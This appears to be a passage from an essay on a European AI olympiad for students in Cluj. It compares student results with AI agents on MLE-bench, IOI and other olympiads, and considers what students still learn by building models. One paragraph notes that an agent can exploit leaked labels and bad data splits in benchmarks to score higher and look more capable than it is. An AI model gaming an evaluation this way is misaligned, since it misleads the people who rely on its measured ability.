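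Students in Cluj had an average of 100 minutes per task, far less than these agents had. The closest comparison is in *ScienceFlow* (2026), whose agent reached medal level in 35 of the 75 contests within four hours and in 54 by the end. These figures count a contest if any of three runs succeeded, so a single run would do worse. But Kaggle's leaderboards include professionals who had weeks to work, and a school contest is probably easier to win.

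Medal counts are a crude way to compare AI agents. In one example from *MLE-World (2026)*, an agent won gold twice as often as another but ranked about 10 percentile points lower on average against human competitors. In the same experiments, a single task produced 17 of the 31 golds. Medal tables for students have the same weakness, which is another reason to look at the scores from Cluj as well as the medals.

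A more serious objection is that the Kaggle contests are old. Winners have often published their solutions, and a language model may have read them during training, whereas the datasets in Cluj were new. Results from informatics suggest that memory is not the main explanation. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tested models on three years of problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, including the 2026 problems, which were published after the models were trained. The models had no internet access and, unlike human contestants, no feedback on their scores. In November, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both solved every problem.

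AI systems have also reached gold-medal scores at other school olympiads. For 2025, *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) lists gold-level AI results of 83.3% in mathematics and up to 88.9% in informatics. The agent system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reached the gold threshold at the 2026 olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry and informatics.

Given these results, a current agent would very likely have won a medal in Cluj and might well have beaten the winning score of 323 points. EUROAI would already be out of date if its aim were to find people who can produce a good small model in five hours.

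### What is left for a student to learn

The best argument for the Olympiad comes from flaws in MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues list as a known problem that the same speakers can appear in both the training and the test data of its contest on recognising spoken words. The invented library task has the same mistake, with the same handwriting on both sides of the split. In another MLE-bench contest, about requests for free pizza, one column of the data gives away the answer, which makes a perfect score trivial.

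Experienced researchers built this benchmark and still missed the mistakes. An agent that exploits them scores higher and looks more capable than it is. A student who has once lost points to a bad data split will be quicker to suspect a result that looks too good.

However, this is an argument for teaching people to check models, and building models from scratch may not be the quickest way to learn to do that. An interpretability task with a planted flaw, like the chestnut model that relied on the table, would train this skill more directly. AI agents might also be able to solve such tasks, so the [rules on assistants](#) would matter just as much.

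Burloi's advice not to let AI think in your place is about learning rather than AI's usefulness. In the same interview with Mărăcine, he argues that students who leave all their homework to ChatGPT harm their own learning. He used ChatGPT himself before he knew how it worked, became curious about the concepts he did not know, and began to experiment, though another student could have used it to avoid learning those concepts.

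One gold medallist's experience is weak evidence about students in general, but his argument does not weaken as agents improve. Nobody needs a sixteen-year-old's essay or letter classifier. The student does the exercise to learn from it, and a better agent makes the exercise easier to skip.

It is less clear how much of that knowledge will last. A student who trains a small image network learns techniques that may be obsolete by graduation, and understanding a network with 24,000 weights takes much less than understanding a large language model. The habits of looking at the data first, keeping the test examples separate and asking what a score measures last longer. A contest could reward these habits by giving points for a short written explanation of why the model works and where it fails, with a few questions from the jury to check that the student wrote it.
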